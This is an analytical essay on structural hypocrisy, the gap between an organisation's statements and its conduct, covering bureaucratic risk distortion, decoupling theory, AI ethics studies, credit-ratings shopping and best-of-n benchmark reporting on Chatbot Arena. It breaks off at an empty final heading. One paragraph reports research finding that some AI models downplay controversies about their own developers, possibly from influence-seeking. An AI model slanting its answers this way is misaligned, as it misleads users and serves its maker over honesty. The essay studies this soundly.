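# Structural hypocrisy: how organisations misrepresent themselves without individual hypocrites

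## What the claim says and how to test it

Structural hypocrisy is a lasting gap between what an organisation says about itself and what it does, caused by the organisation's incentives rather than by anyone's plan to deceive. A transport agency that underestimates the cost of railway after railway may be an example, and so may a space agency whose managers quote a much lower risk of disaster than its engineers do. Economists and sociologists have written about such gaps in government offices and firms since at least the 1960s. The subject now also matters for artificial intelligence companies, because much of what outsiders know about the abilities and safety of AI systems comes from the companies that build them.

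The claim is that people who respond sensibly to the incentives of their jobs can together give the public a false picture, even though none of them intends to. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one course of action more attractive than another, such as a promotion, a grant or an awkward meeting with the boss. The claim is easy to make about almost any organisation one dislikes, so it needs definitions strict enough to exclude some cases.

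### Hypocrisy in a person and in an organisation

The word "hypocrisy" comes from Greek terms for playing a part on stage. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions of thought about it. In one, the hypocrite preaches principles he is not really committed to, in order to mislead or manipulate. In the other, he holds other people to standards he excuses himself from, and he need not pretend. Whether hypocrisy must be intentional is still disputed.

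Both traditions start from a mismatch between what a person says, especially about what others should do, and what that person does. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, use this minimal definition but note that many philosophers find it too thin. Some add a false claim to moral superiority, and others add deception. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, use two examples to explain why a mismatch isn't enough. A dieter who praises the Atkins diet for weeks and then gives in to a chocolate cake is weak, not hypocritical, and someone who has changed her mind is only inconsistent over time. On their account, the hypocrite's mismatch undermines his claim to moral authority, which is roughly his standing to earn esteem and to give praise and blame. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* also distinguishes hypocrisy from the inconsistency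 of a person who does not know what he ought to have known.

People already accuse institutions as well as individuals of hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein mention the United States, which critics call hypocritical over foreign policy and domestic surveillance, and *Legal Hypocrisy* (2019) argues that treating hypocrisy as a personal failing misses the more dangerous case of laws and institutions that act against the values they avow. In an organisation, however, the person who speaks is usually not the person who acts. A press officer who drafts a safety pledge does not run the laboratory, and the engineer who skips a test may never have read the pledge. The pledge and the practice can therefore conflict without any one person knowing about both. Weakness of will and pretence have no obvious place in such a case, but ignorance does, because somebody could have compared the pledge with the practice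 and nobody did.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take talk of an organisation's character. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) starts from everyday remarks, such as that a jury is fair-minded or a police force institutionally racist, and examines whether a group is anything more than the sum of its members. According to *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jennifer Lackey holds that a group can lie when no member lies, because people can authorise someone else to speak for them. They cannot authorise someone else to believe for them, so her account of group belief is more cautious. *Institutional self-deception* goes further and argues that an institution can deceive itself without any individual in it being self-deceived.

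Structural hypocrisy, as defined above, does not depend on the outcome of that argument. An observer can compare an organisation's statements with its conduct and look for the cause of any difference without deciding whether the organisation has a mind. (The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson uses "organised hypocrisy" for a related pattern, in which organisations answer conflicting demands with talk, decisions and actions that do not match.) The definition replaces individual deceit with misrepresentation, which is a public statement, or set of statements, that gives its audience a false picture, whatever the speaker's state of mind. A statement can do this even if every sentence in it is true. O'Brien and Whelan discuss an "honest hypocrite", who admits that he does not do as he says. An organisation that openly publishes its own failures is in a better position than that person,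 because its account of itself now matches its conduct.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Nobody set out to deceive" can mean quite different things.

In the sincere version, nobody says anything they believe is false. An engineer reports what she saw and a manager repeats it in good faith, but the organisation's account is still false, either because it omits something no one measured or because the true reports are misleading when combined. This version is the most surprising. It is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people believed at the time.

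In the shaded version, everyone slants what they say a little, choosing from the statements they could defend to a colleague the one that best suits them or their employer. The economist Albert Breton gives a motive for this in his work on bureaus: officials withhold or change information on its way up so that superiors and politicians form a "good" image of them and grant what they want.

In the knowing version, individuals lie because the system requires it. An honest bid loses, or an honest forecast is sent back for revision until it changes. Some of these people may be committing fraud in the legal sense. The problem is still structural because the liars are interchangeable. None of them designed the arrangement, and dismissing them would leave it intact.

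The economic theory of bureaucracy makes the shaded version easy to believe, but it does not settle which version is true of a given office. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumed that officials want power, income and security, but also take pride in good work and wish to serve the public. He concluded that much of the behaviour people scold bureaucrats for is a rational response to their incentives.

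### A risk passes through five layers

Suppose an analyst puts the risk that a project fails badly at 10%. Her estimate passes through five layers of management before the director announces it. At each layer the manager has a margin of judgement of about a fifth, so that no one could call him dishonest for writing 8 where he had read 10, and each has some small reason to prefer the lower number. The estimate falls to 8%, then 6.4%, 5.1%, 4.1% and finally 3.3%. In one line:

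10% × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3%

The director announces a third of the risk that the analyst found, although nobody changed the number by more than a fifth. An inspector who compared each manager's figure with the one below it would find five defensible judgements. The inspector would see the problem only by comparing the first figure with the last, which is why Downs thought hierarchies needed channels that bypass the middle, even if these looked wasteful. He also hypothesised that distortions on the way up tend to accumulate as the number of levels rises, and that the people at the top may receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own wishes. His short paper offers no data for this hypothesis.

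If each manager were instead as likely to raise the figure by a fifth as to lower it, the average result would still be 10%, with half of all outcomes above that and half below, and five cuts in a row would occur once in 32 times. Plain loss of information is closer to this second chain. Econlib describes how details drop out as an expert's opinion travels through a firm because people summarise to save time, translate jargon and take metaphors literally, even when no personal motives are involved. This garbling makes a report less reliable, but it gives no general reason for the report to become rosier. One possible exception is that caveats are easy to cut from a long report, and cutting them makes it sound more certain than its author was.

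The arithmetic is the same in all three versions of the claim. Each manager may sincerely think the layer below is too nervous, the managers may know they are shading the estimate down, or the last manager may know that the analyst wrote 10% and that the director will not accept it. The announced 3.3% is consistent with all three, so telling them apart requires memos, testimony or private estimates.

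Not every optimistic figure comes from a chain like this. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the Space Shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, while the NASA management they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. If each layer of management cut the estimate by a fifth, it would take 26 layers to get from the first figure to the second. Optimism did not simply rise with rank, since engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. The low figures may have started as requirements, in which case no chain of managers was needed to produce them. When discussing the booster rockets, NASA officials argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily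 very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was so or that it ought to be.

### The three-part test

A gap between words and conduct can have several causes. A case counts as structural hypocrisy here if it meets three conditions:

1. The statements err in one direction.
2. New staff of ordinary honesty would repeat the error.
3. Changed incentives would reduce it.

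The five-layer chain passes because of how it was constructed. Every change is downward, and five new managers with the same margin and the same small reasons would do what the old ones did. If the firm began to compare forecasts with results and promote the accurate forecasters, so that each manager cut by a tenth instead of a fifth, the director would announce 5.9%.

Honest error does not explain misrepresentation that consistently favours the organisation, since mistakes that nobody has a reason to make should fall on both sides of the truth. Fraud does not normally explain misrepresentation that continues after the staff change, because a deception planned by a few people for their own gain ends when they are removed. Individual self-deception usually cannot explain this persistence either. If a founder misrepresents his product because he cannot bear to hear that it does not work, the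 misrepresentation ends when he leaves.

Structural hypocrisy is harder to distinguish from a bias that everyone shares. If people in general are too optimistic about their own plans, their errors will lean in the same direction and their successors will repeat them, even without an incentive to do so. Only the remaining condition, that changing the incentives would reduce the error, distinguishes the two. Evidence on this condition is the scarcest because organisations seldom change their incentives for the sake of research.

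In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion, from different regions and periods. The cost estimates behind the decisions to build were systematically too low, which meets the condition on direction about as well as any data could. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues conclude from this that error cannot explain the estimates and that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, meaning lying.

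Ruling out error does not establish lying, because the estimates would be just as lopsided under the sincere and shaded versions. A comment in Access Magazine (2016) on the study called people who intentionally falsify numbers corrupt, but considered them less pervasive than people who promote low costs and high ridership while earnestly believing they are honest professionals. Bent Flyvbjerg himself treats optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as separate problems, one psychological and one political, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

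The evidence on the other two conditions is indirect. Pacific Standard's *Derailing the Boondoggle* reports that Flyvbjerg's data came from 20 nations on five continents and that he saw no sign of modellers improving their estimates. It would be odd if so many separate offices had all happened to hire unusually dishonest people. The same article describes earlier work by an analyst named Pickrell on rail projects in eight American cities. Pickrell held that no technical improvement could fix the estimates, and that only an overhaul of federal grants and local financing would bring them into line with real costs. His view fits the condition on incentives, but it is a prediction, not an observed result. A city that changed its funding rules and then forecast accurately would be much better evidence. According to the article, the US Department of Transportation soon stopped funding research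 of this kind.

### When a bad measure becomes a misrepresentation

Incentives affect an organisation's measurements before they affect its public statements. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. A test score is informative as long as the usual way to get a high one is to know the subject. Once a school's budget depends on the score, teachers find other ways to raise it, such as drilling last year's questions, and the score rises without anyone having to cheat, while students' knowledge stays the same. In a RAND report on American defence management, J. A. Stockfisch made the related argument that the quality of information in general would not improve until managers recognised how it depended on the incentives for producing it.

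A distorted measure becomes a misrepresentation only when someone offers it to the public as evidence of what it no longer measures, and the public believes it. If the school keeps the scores to itself, it has misled no one outside. If it publishes them with a note that pupils practised on very similar questions, a careful reader can discount them. Likewise, in the example of the five layers, the false picture stays inside the organisation until the director speaks publicly.

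This distinction helps to sort the kinds of document in which AI companies describe their products and themselves. Goodhart's law applies most directly to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which people score and compare AI models. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Even if every score in it is accurate, it can mislead by leaving out scores that would have changed readers' overall impression. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The way to check a framework is to compare it with what the company later does.

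*Corporate Loyalty* (September 2026) reports that some popular AI models downplay controversies about the companies that made them, although those companies profess neutrality or truth-seeking as guiding principles. The tilt has a direction, which meets the first condition, but the experiments do not show why it occurs. The paper considers three explanations, which may all be true at once. The first would make some of the companies' public statements dishonest or misleading. The second is that a company developed its model in a way that predictably protects its reputation, without intending to. The third is that the model itself seeks influence. Whether a new team would reproduce the tilt, or different incentives would remove it, depends on how the companies train their models and what they reward their staff for. The paper invites the companies to study and report on the training.

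## Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

When an organisation's pledge conflicts with its practice, anyone with access to both could notice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organisation may do better if nobody compares the two. Their article is a starting point for later research on decoupling, which is the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily work, or of that work from its stated aims.

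Most theories at the time held that organisations have departments, job titles, written goals and procedures because these coordinate complicated work. But field research kept finding that people broke rules and left decisions unimplemented, and that inspections were too vague to control the work. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, something else must explain why organisations have so much of it.

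Meyer and Rowan propose that formal structure brings an organisation support from outside. Modern societies have settled beliefs, which they call myths, about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. People take these myths for granted without checking whether they work, though they may be true, and laws, professional training and public opinion enforce them. Having the expected departments makes it easier for a firm to borrow money and keep its staff committed, and stops it looking negligent to insurers and courts. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economic forecasts can help even if nobody reads or believes them, because having them reassures investors beforehand and lets managers show, if the plan fails, that they followed a prudent procedure.

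The organisation also has work to do, and general rules fit particular cases badly. The official curriculum may not suit a given class, and a bus company must run its required routes even if few people ride them. The rules also contradict one another, because they come from different parts of society. Meyer and Rowan consider four solutions and find each incomplete. An organisation that rejects the expected structure loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient without that structure. One that follows every rule and cuts itself off from outsiders soon cannot manage its dealings with them. One that admits that its structure does not fit its work undermines its own legitimacy, and one that promises reform concedes that the present structure is wrong.

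The remaining option is to keep the formal structure separate from the work. Managers delegate the work to professionals without watching them closely. Goals become vague or shift to things that are easy to certify. A hospital can report how many patients it treated but say little about how many it cured, and a school can report how many students graduated but say little about what they learned.

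Inspection threatens this arrangement because it could put the gap on record. It also implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest, which is bad for morale. People inside the organisation therefore assume good faith and overlook anomalies. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments likewise accept certificates at face value, since this is more stable than checking the work. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff try to make things work informally, and trusting them may be the best way to get real effort from people who cannot follow all their official instructions.

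The theory also predicts that decoupling will be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but they have no comparable way to test a high-school graduate. Meyer and Rowan report no data of their own, but they suggest studies that could test their propositions, such as an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

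On this account, an organisation can misrepresent itself without making any explicit claim. For example, an outsider who learns that a factory has a safety department infers that somebody is controlling the hazards. The account best fits the sincere version of structural hypocrisy, because everyone assumes the others do what their job titles suggest. It also leaves some room for the shaded version, since a person has to notice an anomaly before overlooking it.

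### The school and the Town Hall

Meyer and Rowan focus mainly on the conflict between looking proper and getting work done. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, concentrates on contradictory outside demands. People expect a company to make high profits and also to provide many jobs, good working conditions and little pollution. City residents want more than the city's taxes will pay for.

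An organisation in this position can satisfy people with three kinds of output: talk, which includes speeches, annual reports and statements of goals; decisions, which appear in minutes and budgets; and action, which produces goods, services and buildings. It can contradict itself more easily in talk and decisions than in action, provided that nobody has to carry out everything that was said and decided.

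Brunsson illustrates this with Runtown, a Swedish local government whose conduct he followed over eight years. Voters wanted large investments, but the city had money for only one. Before an election the leading politicians ranked 44 projects and put a new school first. During the campaign they said the city would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election the same politicians ranked the projects again. The school was now second from last, above only a project that the city had formally approved before the election. A month later the budget left out both and included four others. The following year the city carried out only one of the four, a new Town Hall.

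By then the city had backed many investments and paid for one, but many groups had received something. Supporters of the school had the first list and the campaign, and supporters of the four budgeted projects had a formal decision.

Brunsson argues that talk and action can differ, and that talk in one direction can make action in the other direction easier. He cites Rombach's study of Swedish municipalities under pressure to provide more services without raising taxes. The municipalities discussed efficiency measures but carried out none of them, and they increased both services and taxes. Taxpayers who wanted spending restrained heard officials take up their concern, while people who wanted services received them. If officials had said openly that they intended to spend more, they would have offered those taxpayers nothing and probably met more resistance.

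He suggests that the same mechanism could explain why socialist governments often find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages. His other example is the liberal government that came to power in Sweden after 44 years of socialist rule and took more of the country's industry into public ownership than any other government. He introduces this explanation with a "maybe", and some caution is warranted, because a government may take over failing firms because they are failing, whatever it has said about public ownership.

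None of this requires any individual to be inconsistent. One group can make the speeches, another can draw up the budget and a third can build, each acting on its own views. A budget may also be a compromise that nobody fully supports. In Runtown, however, some individuals clearly were inconsistent. The same politicians drew up both lists. Some of them also voted for decisions in the city's executive, where they thought unity mattered, and against the same decisions in the council, where they thought their job was to show disagreement. Executive meetings were normally closed to the public, so voters could watch only the council vote. New politicians in the same two bodies might well behave the same way. But people who vote both ways on one decision know they are doing so, which puts at least this part of the case closer to the knowing version than to the sincere one.

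In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Brunsson turns the pattern into advice for leaders. According to Skelley's summary in *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration* (2000), they should keep their distance from the people who do the work. That distance lets them set unrealistic goals, which may at least widen their staff's idea of what is feasible, and accept responsibility for results they do not control. When critics object to the gap, leaders should reform the organisation's formal structure, rules and ideology, but not its actions. Skelley admires the theory but considers the evidence slim, because it consists largely of case studies that Brunsson interprets to fit his hypotheses.

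### When everyone follows the policy

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, use the term "gap between policy and practice" for cases where nobody carries out a policy, such as an unenforced No Smoking rule. They argue that a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out the policy but it does not serve its aim, has become more common and more important.

They attribute the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to technology firms and explain that outsiders now tend to see an ignored policy as a moral failure. An organisation therefore has good reason to make sure its staff follow the policy, but less reason to find out whether the policy works, especially if results are hard to measure.

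Suppose a company with 50 warehouses requires each manager to complete a safety checklist every month. All 600 checklists arrive on time, and the company's annual report truthfully gives a completion rate of 100%. But the checklist is about fire exits and warning signs, while most injuries happen when people lift heavy boxes on the night shift, so the number of injuries stays the same. Many readers of the report will still think the warehouses have become safer.

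No manager in this example has skipped a check or exaggerated anything, and an auditor who compared the policy with the records would find nothing wrong unless she also asked about injuries. This makes a gap between means and ends harder to detect than an ignored policy, which an outsider can discover by comparing the rule with what people do. If Meyer and Rowan are right that organisations of this type tend to stop collecting figures on results, the data needed to detect the gap may not exist. The error also favours the company, because a completion rate can make it look careful even when the checks achieve nothing.

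Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations try to monitor work whose connection with its aim is unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, they reform constantly, and resources move away from their main goals. In the warehouses, after a year with many injuries, the company might add a second checklist and hire someone to collect it.

### Does the talk bind the speaker?

Brunsson treats hypocrisy as a normal way to handle conflicting demands, and thinks it has advantages. An organisation that tries to be consistent may have to choose one group and lose the others, or agree on a compromise that satisfies nobody. He points out that universities, churches and states, which are good at reflecting contradictory demands, have survived for centuries, whereas the average industrial company has a short life. This is weak evidence for the benefits of hypocrisy, because these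 institutions may have survived for other reasons, such as states' power to collect taxes by force.

A different defence is that talk can help to make itself true, even if it is untrue of the organisation at first. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, use the term "aspirational talk" for managers' statements about what they hope their organisation will do. When a company announces a sustainability policy, its managers may not know how to carry it out, but the announcement still gives employees and critics something to quote, and staff may begin to work out what the policy requires.

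The argument draws on the philosopher John Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something, such as making a promise, from the effect of the words on listeners. A promise is still a promise if nobody acts on it, but its effects depend on other people. Christensen and colleagues therefore do not claim that announcements always lead to action. They also set aside whether the spokesperson was sincere, arguing that sincerity is hard to establish and does not determine whether the statement succeeds.

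Brunsson's own theory implies the objection that people who wanted change may stop asking for it if talk satisfies them. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, discuss his example of an organisation that sets up a council for gender equality. The council reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, so action can wait. They also cite BP, whose "Beyond Petroleum" campaign let the company endorse sustainability while it kept its focus on fossil fuels.

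Christensen and colleagues respond that Brunsson has replaced one simple rule, that action follows talk, with an equally simple one, that action contradicts talk. They also object that he concentrates on the short term. The story of the school in Runtown supports this objection, since it covers less than a year by Brunsson's own count. Parents might have kept reminding councillors of the campaign until the city built the school five years later, in which case the talk would have had some effect.

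Evidence could settle the disagreement over whether talk relieves the outside pressure on an organisation or binds it to act. Researchers would need to compare two groups of similar organisations under the same pressure, only one of which had made a public commitment. They would follow both groups for several years, measuring conduct with data that the organisations did not produce themselves and tracking pressure by, for instance, counting complaints and critical press reports. If talk relieves pressure, complaints should fall soon after the announcement, and the organisations that made it should improve no faster than the others. If talk binds them, critics should keep citing the commitment, and those organisations should improve faster than the others after a delay.

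Such a comparison could mislead, because organisations that already intend to improve are more willing to promise it and might improve more even without the promise. A trade association could reduce this problem by obliging all its members to make the same pledge on the same day, so that members did not choose individually whether to pledge. The wording probably matters too, since a pledge with a figure and a date is easier to check than a statement of values, and critics can use it for longer. The same points apply to the safety pledges of AI companies. So far the defence is mostly conceptual, and the Runtown case has no comparison group, so neither side has shown which effect is more common.

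### AI ethics staff and product managers

By the early 2020s many technology companies had published principles for ethical AI and hired people to apply them. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people about this work. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. They also spent about 40 hours at talks and conferences in 2022, so their study describes the industry around that time.

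Product teams generally welcomed the ethics staff and agreed with them in principle. But senior managers set the launch dates, and the ethics staff had no authority to delay a launch. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when there was little time left to change it.

Performance metrics were another obstacle, because companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern whom the study calls James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving activity on its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he could not recall seeing any that was concrete enough. The third obstacle was constant reorganisation. James had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff kept losing the contacts and knowledge they depended on. As a result, raising a problem was a personal risk. One man who had started the work on AI ethics at his company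 left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection.

An answer from a director who did not work on ethics illustrates Meyer and Rowan's argument. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and he said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed and reviewed its launches. He seems to have taken the existence of the reviews as evidence that they worked, even though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

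Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for a gap between means and ends, because fairness is hard to measure. But much of what their interviewees describe is companies not carrying out their policies, with reviews that happen too late to affect the product or do not happen at all. Their evidence for a gap between means and ends is a smaller detail about engineers who, when ethics staff gave them tools for measuring fairness, asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. A team could reach either figure and report it before anyone had decided what fairness required.

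In Ali and colleagues' account, power lay with the product managers, who coordinate a product's development and control much of its time and budget. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which Google funded, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. The sample is limited because only about a fifth of the survey respondents worked in IT, and using generative AI at work was enough to take part.

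About 77% of survey respondents said it was unclear what responsible use meant, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee said promotions depended on shipping products. Another said so many teams had to approve a product that he trusted his colleagues to have checked it. Product managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by others. They expected specialist teams or senior managers to make the ethical decisions, while ethics staff thought product managers made them. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

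The product manager who trusted his colleagues is good evidence for the sincere version. He could tell a customer in good faith that the company had checked the product and still be wrong. The ethics staff, however, knew that reviews came late or not at all. One product manager described a "void" between companies' mission statements and their conduct. Knowing about a gap but finding it risky to speak up fits the shaded version better than the knowing one, because it is not the same as lying. The interviews are better evidence of decoupling than of misrepresentation, but neither study rules out the knowing version, because neither focused on the people who write the companies' public statements.

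Decoupling alone does not show what people intended. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where they responded locally, without coordination across the firm, some responses were intentional and others emerged without intent.

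The two technology studies provide some evidence on the other conditions of the three-part test. Several of the ethics staff had worked at more than one company and described similar obstacles, which suggests that replacing the people would not remove the gap. Smith and colleagues found that respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to report costly practices such as audits and bias tests. They found no statistically significant link for two cheaper practices, protecting private data and documenting how systems work. This is roughly what one would expect if incentives affected conduct, although the survey relies on self-reports from one point in time.

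More caution is needed with the claim in the study's abstract that good organisational conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely. The figure is an odds ratio for the link between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If 5% of people without such a policy did this testing, the reported ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 43% of people with one did, a share between eight and nine times as large. Only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing, and the survey cannot show whether the policies led to the tests or whether companies that already ran tests were more likely to write policies.

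## Selective disclosure: honest measurements that add up to a false picture

In the technology companies that Ali and colleagues studied, ethics reviews often came late or did not happen. But even a company with excellent checks can mislead the public by publishing some true results and withholding others. This is called selective disclosure, and two economists worked out how it happens while trying to explain why so many mortgage-backed securities had inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

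### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a security is to pay what it promises. Since the early 1970s, the firm selling the security (the issuer) has usually paid for the rating. The issuer typically shows an agency the plan for a new security and asks for a "shadow rating". This rating stays private unless the issuer pays the agency to publish it, and an issuer that dislikes it can try another agency.

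*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every rating agency is honest, leaving aside the worry that agencies flatter the firms that pay them. In its model, a rating equals the security's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The issuer can buy one or two ratings, decides which to publish, and then auctions the security.

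Suppose two agencies rate many securities that each deserve 70 points out of 100, and each agency's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each agency's ratings average 70, so neither is biased upwards. But if issuers always publish only the higher of the two ratings, the ratings investors see average 75.6.

Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one with noisier ratings. For a simple bond, with rating errors of about 1 point, hiding the lower rating would gain the issuer only half a point. It would also cost the issuer money, because investors pay more when they are surer of an asset's value, and a second rating makes them surer. Issuers of simple assets therefore publish every rating. Above a certain level of complexity, the agencies disagree so much that issuers profit from hiding the lower rating, and they start to shop for ratings. An issuer who plans to do this may even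 prefer a more complex asset, since its ratings will be more spread out. There is an upper limit, because investors largely ignore extremely noisy ratings, which gives issuers less reason to pay for them.

Competition makes the bias worse. With three agencies in the example above, the best rating would average 78.5, and with five it would average 81.6. Competition normally benefits the customer, and here the customer is the issuer, who gains from having more ratings to choose from.

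Issuers had paid for ratings for about thirty years before the crisis, so investors had plenty of time to notice a bias. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that for most of that time there was little bias to notice, because most assets were simple. Issuers sold less than $10 billion of structured collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) in 2000, and nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors who did not realise how much the mix of assets had changed could reasonably go on trusting ratings that had served them well.

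The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Skreta and Veldkamp cite Mason and Rosner's finding that complex debt obligations defaulted significantly more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts this, but so would a model in which agencies flattered their clients. They also concede that the episode may have been bad luck, since the errors in the ratings were correlated and the new securities had short histories.

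### Why readers do not simply discount

Rational buyers should be able to see through selective disclosure, but only if they know that sellers may be hiding something. They can then assume that any rating a seller withholds is bad. The seller with the best rating will therefore publish it, the seller with the next best will publish to avoid looking worse than he is, and so on until only the worst seller has anything to gain from silence. Skreta and Veldkamp mention an earlier model by Shavell in which partial disclosure unravels in this way.

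Someone who reads a single published rating does not know how many agencies the issuer asked or how much they disagreed. She needs both facts to work out how much to subtract from the rating.

Subtracting a standard amount from every rating would correct the average but penalise the issuers that behaved well. If readers took off 5.6 points, an issuer that had asked only one agency would look 5.6 points worse than it was, and would have a new reason to shop around. For the three-part test, this means that general suspicion among readers can remove the misrepresentation on average but leave in place the incentive that caused it.

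### The best of several scores

AI developers are often in the issuer's position. Near the end of development they have several variants of a model, which differ in the details of their training. They can score all of them and publish the highest score.

Suppose a developer has n variants that are all equally good. Each score contains a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two variants have correlation r. On average the best score exceeds the truth by

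s × √(1 − r) × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula follows from a model of correlated scores that Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, also use. It splits each error into a part that all the variants share, such as a batch of unusually easy questions, and a part peculiar to one variant. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so choosing the top one gains nothing from it. Only the remaining fraction of the variance, 1 − r, gives the developer anything to choose from. With s at 10 points, the best score is too high by these amounts:

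| Variants (n) | mₙ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 | 14 | 6.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. If the errors are independent, going from one variant to ten adds about 15 points, and the next seventeen add fewer than 5. So a modest limit on private tests would leave much of the bias in place.

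A similar bias can arise even if every developer submits only one model and hides nothing. The model at the top of a long list probably got there partly by being lucky with the questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by re-ranking the models on random samples of the questions. Their corrections to the top score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and they consider the overstatement large enough to make the apparent winner statistically fragile. In their analysis, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

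Selective disclosure can also happen inside a single laboratory. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the effect of tuning a model's set-up and reporting the score of the version that did best. Across 11 models whose weights anyone can download, the reported scores were consistently higher than a reference value from repeated simulation. Researchers can do this without intending to exaggerate, since they measured accurately and picked the best result, which was the purpose of the exercise.

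### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests.

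In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled contests from the live site in early 2025 to look for models that providers were testing anonymously. They counted 10 from Google and 27 from Meta in the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. Providers could withdraw anonymously tested models and did not have to publish their scores.

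Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from this by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200. In the text they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in a summary box they report about 100 points from only 10. Under the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first result and about 65 to produce the second. The simulation is therefore of little use for estimating the effect on the real site unless one knows how widely real variants' scores differ.

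In March 2025 they also tested the site itself by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

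The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Both scores had margins of roughly plus or minus 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions is more than two standard errors, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

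Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticised. The paper discloses this and explains that the study grew out of Cohere's submissions to the leaderboard, after staff noticed that the site showed one of their models to visitors less often than commercial rivals' models. Cohere had never tested private variants before the experiment. Being a competitor gave Cohere good reason to look for this kind of problem, but it also makes the paper's estimates worth checking against the reply.

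### The operators' reply

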